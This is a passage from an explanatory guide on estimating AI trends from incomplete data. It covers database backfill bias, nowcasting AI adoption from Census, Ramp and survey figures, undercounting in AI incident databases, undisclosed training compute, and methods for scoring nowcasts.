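Model databases add some older models in a similar way. Epoch AI finds them through highly cited papers, the bibliographies of notable papers, and historical accounts of the field, all of which favour models that turned out to matter. In a hypothetical example, a database holds ten typical models from 2023 with an average score of 50 on some test, and ten from 2024 with an average of 60. Staff then add four models from 2023 that later became influential, each with a score of 80. The 2023 average rises to 58.6, and the measured gain between the two years shrinks from 10 points to 1.4. The 2024 average stays at 60 because that year's influential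 models have yet to be recognised.

Late-added records make a series more accurate when people choose them by something known at the time of the event and search every period equally hard. Examples include entering every model from a conference's proceedings and working through a backlog in date order. Choosing records by what happened later, or searching some years and not others, biases the series. Epoch AI's plan to add 1,000 systems could have improved or biased its data, depending on whether staff drew the systems from complete lists or from lists of the most cited papers.

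The effect of late additions also depends on the question. They help a forecaster who wants to find the largest training run of 2023, however staff found them. They distort averages and success rates the most. Counts fall in between. Each added model did exist, so the total for 2023 becomes more accurate, but the comparison with 2026 gets worse until someone has searched 2026 as thoroughly.

The hedge-fund remedy also applies here. For every period, it uses only the records added within a fixed time of the event, such as six months. This discards good data and requires a report date for each record. Those dates may be easier to recover for Epoch AI's database than outsiders would expect, because the 2024 guide describes a second monthly script that saves a copy of the whole table to the organisation's own storage. If Epoch AI kept those copies, it could publish the month each model first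 appeared in the database.

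## Using faster indicators to estimate current AI adoption

The corrections so far repair a series from its own history. Economists also estimate slow statistics from other data that come out sooner, and a forecaster can try the same with AI adoption. The first step is to choose which adoption figure to estimate. Allen gives three for late 2025:

| Estimate | What it measures | Survey | How often |
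|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | US firms that use AI | Census Bureau's business survey | Every two weeks |
| 41% | Workers who use generative AI at work | Real-Time Population Survey | Every three months |
| 78% | Employment in firms that have adopted AI | Survey of Business Uncertainty, which polls executives | Once, in November 2025 |

All three could be right at once. In a hypothetical economy with ten firms and 200 workers, one firm employs 110 people and the other nine employ 10 each. The large firm and one small firm use AI, so 20% of firms have adopted it, and those two firms employ 60% of all workers. In those two firms, 76 people use AI themselves, and four people in the other firms do too, so 40% of workers use AI. Employment is more concentrated in the real US economy, where firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and 56% of employment. These firms also use AI the most.

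However, firm size explains only part of the gap between 18% and 78%. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), weights the Bureau's own survey responses by employment, which raises the rate from 18% to 32% and closes 14 of the 60 percentage points. To explain the rest, Allen suggests that executives may know more about AI use than whoever fills in the Census form, or may feel pressure to report it, and that Census respondents may think the question refers only to substantial use.

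The worker figure is also hard to reconcile with the Census data. In the working paper, firms whose workers use AI for work tasks account for 41% of employment, so 41% of all workers could use AI only if nearly everyone in those firms did. A household survey also covers government employees, whom a business survey misses, but they would explain the difference only if they used AI far more than other workers do. So a forecaster shouldn't convert one of these figures into another with a fixed formula.

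How much a nowcast can add also depends on its target. The Census rate rose by about half a point a round in the summer of 2026, so a month-old figure is about a point too low, and extending the survey's trend removes most of that error. The worker figure rose by 9.7 points in the year to November 2025, or about 2.4 points between waves, so a faster indicator has more error to correct. The executives' figure has no trend to extend because the survey had included the question only once.

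### How economists nowcast

*Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2007) uses about 200 monthly US series to estimate the current quarter's output growth. The series come out in 35 releases a month. Business surveys cover the month in which they appear, while industrial production covers the month before, so some series end earlier than others. Economists call this a *jagged edge*.

The simplest way to use such data is a *bridge equation*, a regression that links a quarterly statistic to a monthly one. In a constructed example, a survey of workers comes out every three months, and an index of business spending on AI comes out every month. Over five past quarters they rose by these amounts, in percentage points:

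| Quarter | Rise in the index | Rise in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.6 |

The nowcast for the sixth quarter takes four steps:

1. Fit a line to the five quarters: survey rise = 0.8 + 0.4 × index rise.
2. Add up the index for the months already published. It rose by 1.5 points in the first month and 1.1 in the second.
3. Forecast the missing month from the index's own past, say a rise of 1.0. The quarter's total is then 3.6.
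4. Put the total into the equation: 0.8 + 0.4 × 3.6 = 2.24. If the last survey found 50%, the nowcast is 52.2%.

Suppose the third month then comes in at 1.6 instead of 1.0. The surprise is 0.6 points, and 0.4 × 0.6 adds 0.24, so the nowcast becomes 52.5%. If the month had come in at exactly 1.0, the nowcast would not have moved at all. Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2011), in *Nowcasting with daily data*, show that the same rule holds in much larger models, leaving aside revisions to old data:

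new estimate = old estimate + sum of (weight × surprise)

The surprise, called *news*, is the released figure minus the model's forecast of it. Its weight depends on how informative that series is about the target.

A *mixed-frequency regression* leaves out step 3. It puts the monthly figures straight into the equation:

survey rise = a + b × (w₁ × month 1 + w₂ × month 2 + w₃ × month 3)

When the third month of a quarter is missing, the forecaster fits another version of the regression that uses only the first two. Weekly data would require 13 weights, one for each week of the quarter, so mixed-frequency regressions usually set the weights with a curve that has one or two parameters instead of estimating each weight. Schumacher (2014) compares mixed-frequency regressions with bridge equations on euro-area output.

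Neither method copes well with 200 indicators, because the regression would need a coefficient for each. Giannone and colleagues avoid this with a *dynamic factor model*, which assumes that a few hidden factors drive most of the movement in all the series. With one factor f, the model is:

- series i in month t = its average + its sensitivity × f(t) + its own noise
- f(t) = a × f(t−1) + a random shock

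Each series' sensitivity to the factors is estimated from the months for which every series is available. A *Kalman filter* then updates the factors each time a figure arrives, giving more weight to series with less noise. It treats an unreleased figure as infinitely noisy, so that figure gets no weight. Finally, a bridge equation estimates output from the factors. The model needs only two factors.

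In a constructed example, the filter's estimate of the factor has a variance of 1 before any data arrive. A noisy survey (error variance 1) comes out early, and a more accurate production figure (error variance 0.25) comes out late.

| Order of release | Variance after the first release | Variance after both |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, then production | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Production, then survey | 0.20 | 0.17 |

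The survey removes half of the uncertainty if it comes first and almost none if it comes second. Giannone and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. A survey of Philadelphia manufacturers, the first release to cover the current month, improved the estimate most, while industrial production added nothing once the earlier releases were included. For AI adoption, a mediocre indicator that arrives within days can likewise be more useful than a good one that arrives just before the survey.

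### How accurate economic nowcasts are

Giannone and colleagues tested their model on data from 1995 to 2004. In the first month of a quarter, it was less accurate than a forecast of constant growth, and it became more accurate than that forecast only after the second month's jobs report. Beyond the current quarter, neither the model nor professional forecasters beat the constant-growth forecast. The test used data as they stood in 2005, so it left out the effect of later revisions.

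The Atlanta and New York Feds use different kinds of model to nowcast US output. The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* estimates 13 components of output separately, largely with bridge equations, and uses a factor to fill in months not yet published. The New York Fed runs a full factor model. In *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023) rebuilt that model and calculated what the new version would have estimated in past quarters. The table gives errors in the last estimate before the official figure, in percentage points of annualised growth.

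| Nowcast | Before the pandemic | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta Fed, average error | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Wall Street Journal survey of economists, average error | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| New York Fed, root-mean-square error | 1.1 | 2.8 |

The first two rows come from the Atlanta Fed (2022) and run to early 2022. The third runs to early 2023, leaves out the two most volatile quarters of 2020, and uses a measure that penalises large misses more, so it isn't comparable with the first two. From 2011 to mid-2025 the Atlanta Fed's average error was 0.77 points, and the bank sees no compelling evidence that its model beats professional forecasters.

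The models did worst in the spring of 2020. On 10 July, the New York Fed's live estimate for second-quarter GDP was a fall of 15.3% (Sengezer, 2020, *NY Fed's GDP Nowcast for Q2 2020 stands at -15.3%*). The first official figure, three weeks later, was a fall of 32.9%. The rebuilt model ended much closer, at −36.6%, but the New York Fed shows that its estimate was −143.1% in early May, after the April job losses came in. The rebuilt model also benefited from hindsight, through an extra factor that applies only from March to September 2020. Even so, its final estimate was off by 3.7 points, more than the 2.8-point width of its 68% interval.

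Language models are a newer way to nowcast. Zhao and colleagues had four models with web search estimate 16 US statistics hourly before each official release. The main score weights each statistic by how strongly share prices react to surprises in it, and a score of zero matches the median economist in Bloomberg's survey. From December 2025 to May 2026, GPT-5 tied with the economists at +0.004, and the other three models did slightly worse. The models did best on production and housing, and inflation and retail sales accounted for most of the shortfall.

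In a second test, in July and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone scored −0.080, while a team of agents built on the same model scored +0.020. The lone agent strayed too far from the consensus. It predicted an average surprise of 0.97, when real surprises averaged 0.62, and got the direction right only 38% of the time. The team predicted smaller surprises, averaging 0.26, and got the direction right 54% of the time.

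Zhao and colleagues tested models from 2025 on only a few months of data releases, so newer models may do better. AI adoption is harder to estimate in one respect, because an agent has no median forecast from a panel of economists to start from. An agent searching the web for "AI adoption" would also find figures of 18%, 41% and 78%, so the prompt has to specify the survey, the question wording and the unit.

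### Candidate indicators for AI adoption

| Indicator | Speed | Coverage | Main causes of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' six-month plans | Every two weeks, six months ahead | National sample of businesses | Over-optimism, new wording |
| Ramp's spending index | Monthly, within weeks | Over 85,000 customers of one company | New customers, free tools |
| Companies' user counts | Whenever a company announces one | One product, often worldwide | New definitions of a user |
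| Token volumes | Weekly | Customers of one Ramp product | Heavier use by the same firms |

**Firms' plans.** The Census survey also asks whether a business expects to use AI in the next six months. About 9% said yes at the start of 2025, and Allen finds that actual use at the end of June matched this. Goldschlag adds that plans began to climb faster in August 2024 and actual use followed about six months later, which would make plans an early warning of a turning point. But Poleg fits two lines to actual use and finds that it also began to climb faster around August 2024, in which case plans gave no warning.

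Firms' plans overstated growth in AI use after the Census Bureau widened its question. In November 2025, when use was 17.3%, Goldschlag reported that firms expected a rise of about 4 points in six months. A steady rise at that pace would have reached 20.7% by 3 May 2026, but the Bureau found 19.8%, so use had risen by about three quarters of the expected amount. Some overstatement is natural, since a firm that expects to use AI once in six months can say yes to the question about plans but will usually say no when asked about the past two weeks.

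**Card spending.** Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, counts a customer as an AI adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product. The adoption rate was 55.9% in September 2026. Ramp says this probably understates adoption because it misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. But Ramp's customers aren't typical businesses. Among its manufacturers the rate was 60.9%, while the Census survey found 12.2% of manufacturers using AI in late 2025. Reweighting Ramp's customers by industry would not remove this gap, because it exists within a single industry.

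An unrepresentative indicator can still be useful if its relation to the survey is stable. In December 2025, Ramp had 46.6% and the Census Bureau about 18%. There are at least three ways to carry that relation forward, and each gives a different estimate for September 2026:

| What stays the same | Estimate of the Census rate |
|---|---|
| The ratio (2.6) | 21.6% |
| The gap (28.6 points) | 27.3% |
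| The odds ratio (4.0) | 24.2% |
| *Actual Census rate, early October* | *24.6%* |

The odds are the share of adopters divided by the share of non-adopters, so 18% gives 0.18/0.82 = 0.22. Odds suit adoption rates because growth in a rate has to slow as it nears its limit of 100%. This is a single comparison, though, and picking the best of three methods is easy once the answer is known.

An indicator like this is most useful when the survey stops. Ramp's figures continued through the three Census rounds lost to the shutdown of autumn 2025. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* gives 44.8% for October, a rise of 0.9 points, which puts September at 43.9%. The next two reports imply 45.0% for November. Applying the rise in odds from September to November to the last Census rate under the old wording, 9.6%, gives 10.0% for November. This is close to the 10.2% obtained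 by extending the old Census trend across the gap.

Drift can also come from changes at Ramp. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announced new methods for tracking vendors in June 2026, when the index covered more than 70,000 businesses. The new methods seem to have had little effect on the headline rate, because today's index implies 43.8% for September 2025, almost the same as the figure published at the time. Growth in the number of customers may matter more. If 70,000 customers had a rate of 56% and 15,000 new ones had a rate of 50%, the index would drop to 54.9% even if no firm changed its use of AI. Comparing only customers present in both months would remove this effect, but outsiders don't have the records to do it.

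A company's user count covers one product, often worldwide, and includes people who use it only at home. Adding up the companies' counts includes some people more than once, because one person may have several accounts and many people use more than one product. Companies also choose when to publish their counts, and tend to do so when the number is good. Polls offer a slower check, and Epoch AI published polling waves on AI use in March and July 2026.

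Tokens, the units in which AI companies measure text, are a poor guide to how many firms use AI. Among firms that paid for AI in September 2026, the top 1% spent a median of $9,568 per employee per month and the median firm spent $15.70, so a few heavy users can move the total. Price cuts also affect token volume. Between late September and late October, token volume on Ramp's tracking product rose by 37.1% and spending by 8.9%. Sustained for a year, those rates would multiply volume about 60-fold and spending about threefold. Anthropic's share of spending rose from 51.3% to 60.5% in the same four weeks. Tokens are better suited to estimating how intensively existing users work with AI.

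### Google Flu Trends and the case for recalibration

The best-known failure of a fast indicator is Google Flu Trends. Starting in 2008, it used Google searches to estimate flu levels in the United States a week or two before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published official figures. Google's engineers had compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 official data points and kept the terms that matched best. With so many terms and so few data points, some terms matched only because searches for them, like flu, peak in winter.

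*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. In early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figure for doctor visits for flu-like illness. One likely cause was that Google's search engine had begun suggesting related searches, so people with the same symptoms made more flu searches than before. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

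The search data were still useful. Carrying forward the CDC's older figures was more accurate than using Google's estimates, but a model that combined the two had about half the error of Google's estimates and about a quarter less error than the CDC figures alone. Google's mistake was to leave its formula largely unchanged while the estimates erred in the same direction for months.

For AI adoption, a forecaster can recalibrate in this way:

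1. Take the latest survey result and convert it to odds.
2. Multiply those odds by the growth in the indicator's odds since the survey's reference period.
3. Convert back to a percentage.
4. When the next survey result arrives, record the error and start again from the new result.

Drift can then build up only between surveys. The ratio of Ramp's rate to the Census rate fell from 2.59 to 2.27 in the nine months after December 2025, or about 1.5% a month. At an adoption rate of 24.6%, a forecaster who reset the ratio every quarter would be off by about 1.1 points. Resetting it every two weeks would cut that to about 0.2 points. A run of recorded errors in the same direction means that the indicator is drifting, whereas errors in both directions are more likely to be noise.

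When the wording of a survey question changes, the forecaster has to restart the calibration from the first result under the new wording. Recalibrating across the change treats the jump in the survey results as drift in the indicator, which makes the error record meaningless.

### How few survey points there are

The New York Fed fits its model to data from 1985 onwards, or more than 150 quarters. The Real-Time Population Survey has asked about generative AI every quarter since August 2024, which gives at most ten waves by November 2026 and nine changes between them. With so few changes, an unrelated indicator has about a 9% chance of showing a correlation of 0.6 or stronger, positive or negative. A forecaster who tries 20 unrelated indicators has an 84% chance of finding at least one correlation that strong.

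The Census survey has more data points, but each adds little information. The Bureau ran 24 rounds with the wider question before rewording it again in October 2026, and the result rose by an average of 0.3 percentage points a round. The sampling error in the difference between two rounds is about 0.4 percentage points, so most of the movement from one round to the next is noise. Comparing levels instead of changes doesn't help, because any two rising series fit each other well even if they are unrelated.

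With so few points, a forecaster can't estimate a factor model with dozens of indicators, separate weights for each month, or a different equation for each industry. Even in the constructed bridge equation, whose five quarters lie close to the line, the 95% interval for the sixth is about 0.9 points either way. The odds method avoids this problem by assuming that the indicator's odds and the survey's odds grow at the same rate, which leaves no slope to estimate. That assumption may be wrong, but each new survey result tests it. None of these surveys has yet recorded a sustained fall in adoption, so forecasters can't test how the indicators behave during one.

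## Recognising what never reaches the public record

A forecaster can recalibrate a fast indicator because the slower survey it tracks is eventually published. Many AI events never produce a later figure to check against, and correcting for reporting delays can't add events that nobody ever records.

Suppose AI systems cause 100 harmful incidents in a month. Journalists cover 30 of them, and volunteers will eventually enter 20 of those in a database, which holds 10 by the end of the month. A perfect nowcast gives the final count of 20, which is only a fifth of the incidents. The next month also has 100 incidents, but a scandal has made newspapers more interested, so 30 will end up in the database. A perfect nowcast then shows a 50% rise, although only the coverage changed.

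*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports Atherton's view that journalists cover only some AI incidents and that people don't submit all of those to the AI Incident Database.

### A delay correction for the AI Incident Database

Abraham and colleagues started from the database as it stood on 13 October 2025, when it held 1,200 incidents, and studied two kinds separately.

| | Self-driving cars | Deepfakes |
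|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 75 | 296 |
| News reports about them | 565 | 1,114 |
| Period | July 2014 to February 2025 | March 2017 to September 2025 |
| Mean delay | 170 days | 17 days (after 2021) |
| Median delay | about 17 days (worked out from the fitted curve) | 1 day (after 2021) |
| Recent months corrected | 6 | 4 |

For each report they calculated the delay between the incident and the report. They dropped records with negative delays or delays of more than five years, typically 8–13% of the total. They then scaled up the counts for the most recent months to account for the share of reports they expected to be missing. The correction goes back as far as the 95th percentile of observed delays, which was six months for self-driving cars and four for deepfakes. For deepfakes they also capped the correction at five times the raw count, so that a month with one or two early reports couldn't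 produce an absurdly high total.

The self-driving delays fit a *log-normal* curve, in which the logarithm of the delay has a bell-shaped distribution, better than two simpler curves. With the paper's parameters (2.84 and 2.59, for delays in days), the median delay is e^2.84, or 17 days, but about 18% of reports take more than six months and the 95th percentile is over three years. Using a six-month window therefore means counting many months as complete when the paper's own curve implies that more reports are still to come.

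The one-day median delay for deepfakes is also hard to reconcile with the finding that only 38% of the incidents of all kinds that editors added to the database from May to July 2026 had happened in those three months. The likely explanation is that Abraham and colleagues measured the delay to the date of a news article, not to the date an editor entered the incident. A correction based on article dates leaves out the editors' backlog, so it raises the counts for recent months by too little.

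### The check against California's collision reports

California's mandatory collision reports are due within ten days, and companies face penalties if they don't file them. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly totals from 793 of these reports with the database's monthly counts of self-driving incidents.

The correlation was 0.123, on a scale where 1 means the two series rise and fall together and 0 means they are unrelated. Shifting the database's series by two months raised the correlation to 0.199, the highest value for any shift of up to six months in either direction. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

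They also sorted each month of both series into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", using the level of incidents and the recent trend. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

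The clearest failure involves Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the risk measured from the AI Incident Database rose because the press was writing about the company. Even with a perfect correction for reporting delays, measured risk would have risen when it should have fallen.

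Abraham and colleagues conclude that delay isn't the main reason for the mismatch. They are probably right, but there is a better argument for this than the shifting test. Their appendix describes the database series as counted by incident date, so late reporting can't move an incident to a later month. It can only make the counts too low for the last few of the 85 months compared.

The test also uses few incidents, fewer than the full 75 because some happened before 2019. The classification treats a month with no incidents as a separate phase. The database had 46 such months out of 85 and the state's record had none, so the two could have agreed in at most 39 months. The dates given for the comparison also span only 74 months, not 85, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

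Small counts would lower the correlation even if journalists covered a steady share of collisions. The database has very roughly one incident for every dozen collisions. If each collision had an 8% chance of coverage, and monthly collisions averaged 9 with a standard deviation of 5 (the standard deviation is assumed, since the paper doesn't give one), the expected correlation would be only about 0.4. The observed 0.123 is well below that, so coverage probably wasn't steady, but 0.123 is much closer to 0.4 than to 1.

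The two sources also count different things. The state's reports include minor scrapes. The database's self-driving incidents come from several states, and two of the three it rates most serious aren't driverless-car collisions. One is about the navigation app Waze directing drivers towards wildfires, and the other is about claims that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. The study is good evidence that press-based counts don't follow the monthly number of collisions, but it doesn't test whether they miss severe crashes, which journalists are far more likely to cover.

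### Dividing by miles driven

Even a complete count of collisions can't show whether driverless cars are becoming safer, because companies may simply be driving more. The recorded number is a product of three things:

recorded incidents = miles driven × incidents per mile × share recorded

Companies in California also report their autonomous miles, which came to 23.4 million between December 2020 and November 2024. The database has 39 self-driving incidents from those months, or 1.67 per million miles. The raw count stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million miles fell by about 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the incident counts are explained by more driving rather than greater danger. The fall could easily be chance (p = 0.274), and the rate divides incidents that include some from outside California by miles driven only in the state.

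Dividing by miles removes the first term but leaves the product of the other two. If journalists lost interest in minor robotaxi collisions, the reported collision rate per mile would fall, just as it would if the cars improved.

No one counts deepfakes per unit of use, so the study used the popularity of eight projects on the code-sharing site GitHub as a proxy for use, giving less weight to older interest. From February to September 2025 the database had 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in the series, yet the adjusted risk was close to its historical average because the proxy had grown so much. The paper does not settle whether the risk per user fell. It also tried to adjust for press attention using Google search volume for "deepfake". A typical rise in searches was associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect (p = 0.121).

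### Training compute that developers don't disclose

Some of the missing data on training compute is an ordinary backlog, since Epoch AI often adds an estimate months after it lists a model. Developers have decided to keep the rest private, though it looks like part of the same backlog.

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code. In recent years, US developers have not directly reported training compute either.

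Reported parameter counts in the AI Index's charts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI warns that models with undisclosed counts probably hide real growth. The charts show training compute rising over the same period, because outsiders can estimate it without the developer's help. Epoch AI estimates compute from the chips a developer used and for how long, or from the model's architecture and training data. When neither is available, it infers compute from benchmark scores. A forecaster studying how performance depends on compute should leave out the models estimated from their scores, because those estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

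Disclosure also changes over time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on how much they reveal, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects they disclosed least about. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the 2025 edition was the first to update the scoring criteria, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes, and the first to cover Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* gives xAI's score as 14.

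The companies with the largest training runs are among the least open, so the models with known compute are a poor guide to the rest. Weighting the known models can't fix this, because some developers have no directly reported figures to weight.

### Models that developers hold back

A model that a developer uses privately for three months before releasing it enters the public record late, but one that the developer replaces before release will never appear in any public benchmark.

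How unreleased models affect a trend depends on whether the developers' private lead is stable. Suppose capability doubles every 3.6 months and the best private model is always two months ahead of the best public one. The private frontier is then about 1.5 times the public one, but public data still give the right growth rate. If the lead instead grows from one month to four over a year, public models make only nine months of progress in that year. Their capability grows by a factor of 5.7 instead of 10, and the public doubling time is 4.8 months instead of 3.6.

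Anthropic's models show a milder version of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that scores from public models alone could be explained by steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. Adding scores from internal models rules out that explanation and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

Those scores are public because Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of what it saw, which included training compute, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

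Anthropic said it redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping other AI developers speed up. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore see the conclusion and its range, but they can't check whether they would have interpreted the evidence the same way.

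Comparing the public and private versions of one document gives some idea of what such redactions conceal. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Readers of the public version could reasonably have guessed 1.3 or 1.5. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

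A forecaster can use METR's factor of 2 as an expert estimate with a wide range, but shouldn't use it to halve the doubling time of public time horizons. The factor applies to one company and is relative to an older period. A recent doubling time, such as 3.6 months, already includes any acceleration that reached released models.

### Putting bounds on an undisclosed quantity

Data that can't support an estimate may still rule out some values. A *bound* is a limit that follows from what is known plus an assumption weak enough for most people to accept. The calculation below bounds the largest training run finished by the end of 2025.

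The compute used in the largest known training run is a lower bound on the true record, since an undisclosed run can only raise it. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

The upper bound comes from the number of chips. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Stanford HAI also reports that leading models have trained for more than 100 days, so 180 days is a generous limit. That is about 15.6 million seconds, and the total is

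17.1 million × 10^15 × 15.6 million = 2.7 × 10^29 operations

This would require every AI chip in the world to work on one model at full speed for six months. Each further assumption lowers the limit:

| Assumption added | Upper bound | Multiple of the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 × 10^29 | 530 |
| One developer has at most a quarter of the chips | 6.6 × 10^28 | 130 |
| It uses at most half of them for one run | 3.3 × 10^28 | 66 |
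| They average at most half their top speed | 1.7 × 10^28 | 33 |

The three fractions are illustrative guesses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of the computing capacity of five leading developers, which could replace the first fraction. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could double every upper bound. The lower bound depends on the Grok 4 figure, which is itself an estimate. If that figure is three times too high, the lower bound falls to 1.7 × 10^26.

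Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. Extrapolating that growth from Grok 4's release in July 2025 gives roughly 10^27 operations for the end of the year, which is within the bounds. The bounds would also allow a secret run ten times larger, so they don't confirm the estimate. They are more useful against extreme claims, such as a rumour of a 10^30 run. A forecaster who needs a narrower range has to justify a stronger assumption, and the table shows how much each assumption narrows the range.

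### Multipliers and capture–recapture

A second approach uses a *multiplier* from a group where the true total is known. If the database records one in twelve driverless-car collisions, multiplying its count by 12 estimates the total. This assumes that the share recorded is the same in the group being estimated and hasn't changed over time. California's data give little support for a constant share, even within one industry. Applying the same multiplier to deepfakes or chatbot harms would be a guess, since journalists learn about crashes on public streets very differently from how they learn about private fraud.

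Abraham and colleagues compared monthly totals, so their results don't show which collisions reached the database. Matching its California incidents to the state's reports one by one would give better multipliers, because researchers could calculate the share recorded separately for injuries and scrapes, and for each year.

*Capture–recapture* estimates a total from two incomplete lists, and biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For two incident databases with n₁ and n₂ incidents, of which m appear in both, the estimated total is

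N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In a constructed example, one database has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 60 are in both. The second database contains a fifth of the first one's incidents, so it probably contains about a fifth of all incidents, which makes the total about 1,000. The two databases together contain 440, so about 560 incidents are in neither.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. AI incident databases break this assumption because most of them rely on the news. Suppose 5,000 harms happened and journalists covered 1,000. If two databases each draw at random from those 1,000, the estimated total will be about 1,000, which omits the other 4,000 harms. Editors who check each other's lists increase the overlap and lower the estimate further. For press-based databases, the result is best read as a rough minimum.

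Missed matches bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If an analyst misses 10 of the 60 shared incidents, the estimate rises to 1,200. Such misses are likely when the lists use different units, such as reports and incidents. ComplexDiscovery reports that the OECD's monitor reached 435 reports in January 2026 alone, while the AI Incident Database had 362 incidents in all of 2025.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) names other candidates for a second list, including the AIAAIC Repository and the Political Deepfakes Database. A source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as court filings or insurance claims, would come closer to meeting the method's main assumption. Restricting the calculation to severe incidents would make the lists more comparable, but only if people agree on which incidents are severe. In MIT's pilot, two expert reviewers rated the severity of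 10 incidents and reached only "fair" agreement, with a score of 0.31 where 1 is perfect.

### Mandatory reporting

Mandatory reporting avoids most of these assumptions, and California's collision rules show which features matter. They cover every collision, not just serious ones, set a deadline, penalise companies that don't comply, and are paired with a count of miles driven. By contrast, according to Booth, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, require developers to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents. Abraham and colleagues recommend extending the EU's requirement to all types of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe to 15 days for the mildest.

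Mandatory reports still depend on companies noticing an incident and classifying it as reportable. They also work only where someone identifiable operates the system. Regulators can require reports from a robotaxi company, but they have no one to require them from when anonymous people make deepfakes with free software. A new reporting duty changes which incidents are counted, so its counts should form a separate series from the press-based ones.

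## Testing a nowcast and publishing it for forecasters

Nobody can check an estimate of harms that never reach a database. An estimate of what the database will eventually hold is different, because the fuller count arrives later and shows how good the estimate was. Forecasters can also test a method without waiting, by running it on old data and comparing the results with counts that have since filled in. A *real-time test* does this in five steps:

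1. Choose a past date for which someone saved a vintage.
2. Run the whole method on that vintage alone, including the delay estimates and the choice of how much history to use.
3. Record the nowcast and its intervals.
4. Score them against the figure in a later vintage, and score the uncorrected figure the same way.
5. Repeat for every other past date with a saved vintage.

### Scoring the estimates

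A score should judge the intervals as well as the central estimates. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the *interval score*, in which lower is better. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval)

The interval score penalizes a forecast by the distance between the outcome and the interval, which is zero if the outcome falls inside. Narrow intervals score well if they contain the outcome. If they don't, the penalty is larger when the forecaster claimed more confidence, with each unit of distance adding 10 points for an 80% interval and 40 for a 95% interval.

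The *weighted interval score* combines several intervals with the median m. For K intervals and an outcome y, it is

[½ × |y − m| + the sum of (α/2 × interval score)] / (K + ½)

The score is in the same units as the data, and for a single number with no interval it equals the absolute error, so a forecaster can compare a raw count and a nowcast on the same scale. In the constructed reporting triangle, April had 30 incidents on file and a nowcast of 60. If the count eventually reaches 68, the raw count scores 38 and the nowcast, without an interval, scores 8.

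| Estimate for April | 80% interval | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count, 30 | none | 38 |
| Nowcast, 60 | 57 to 63 | 6.4 |
| Nowcast, 60 | 45 to 78 | 4.9 |
| Nowcast, 60 | 20 to 110 | 8.7 |

The baseline for a nowcast is the raw count, because forecasters will use it if they make no correction. Almost any correction is more accurate when half of a month's data has yet to arrive. Improving on the raw count is much harder when a series is nearly complete, or when revisions go up as often as down. For a fair comparison, the forecaster can also put intervals around the raw count, based on its past errors.

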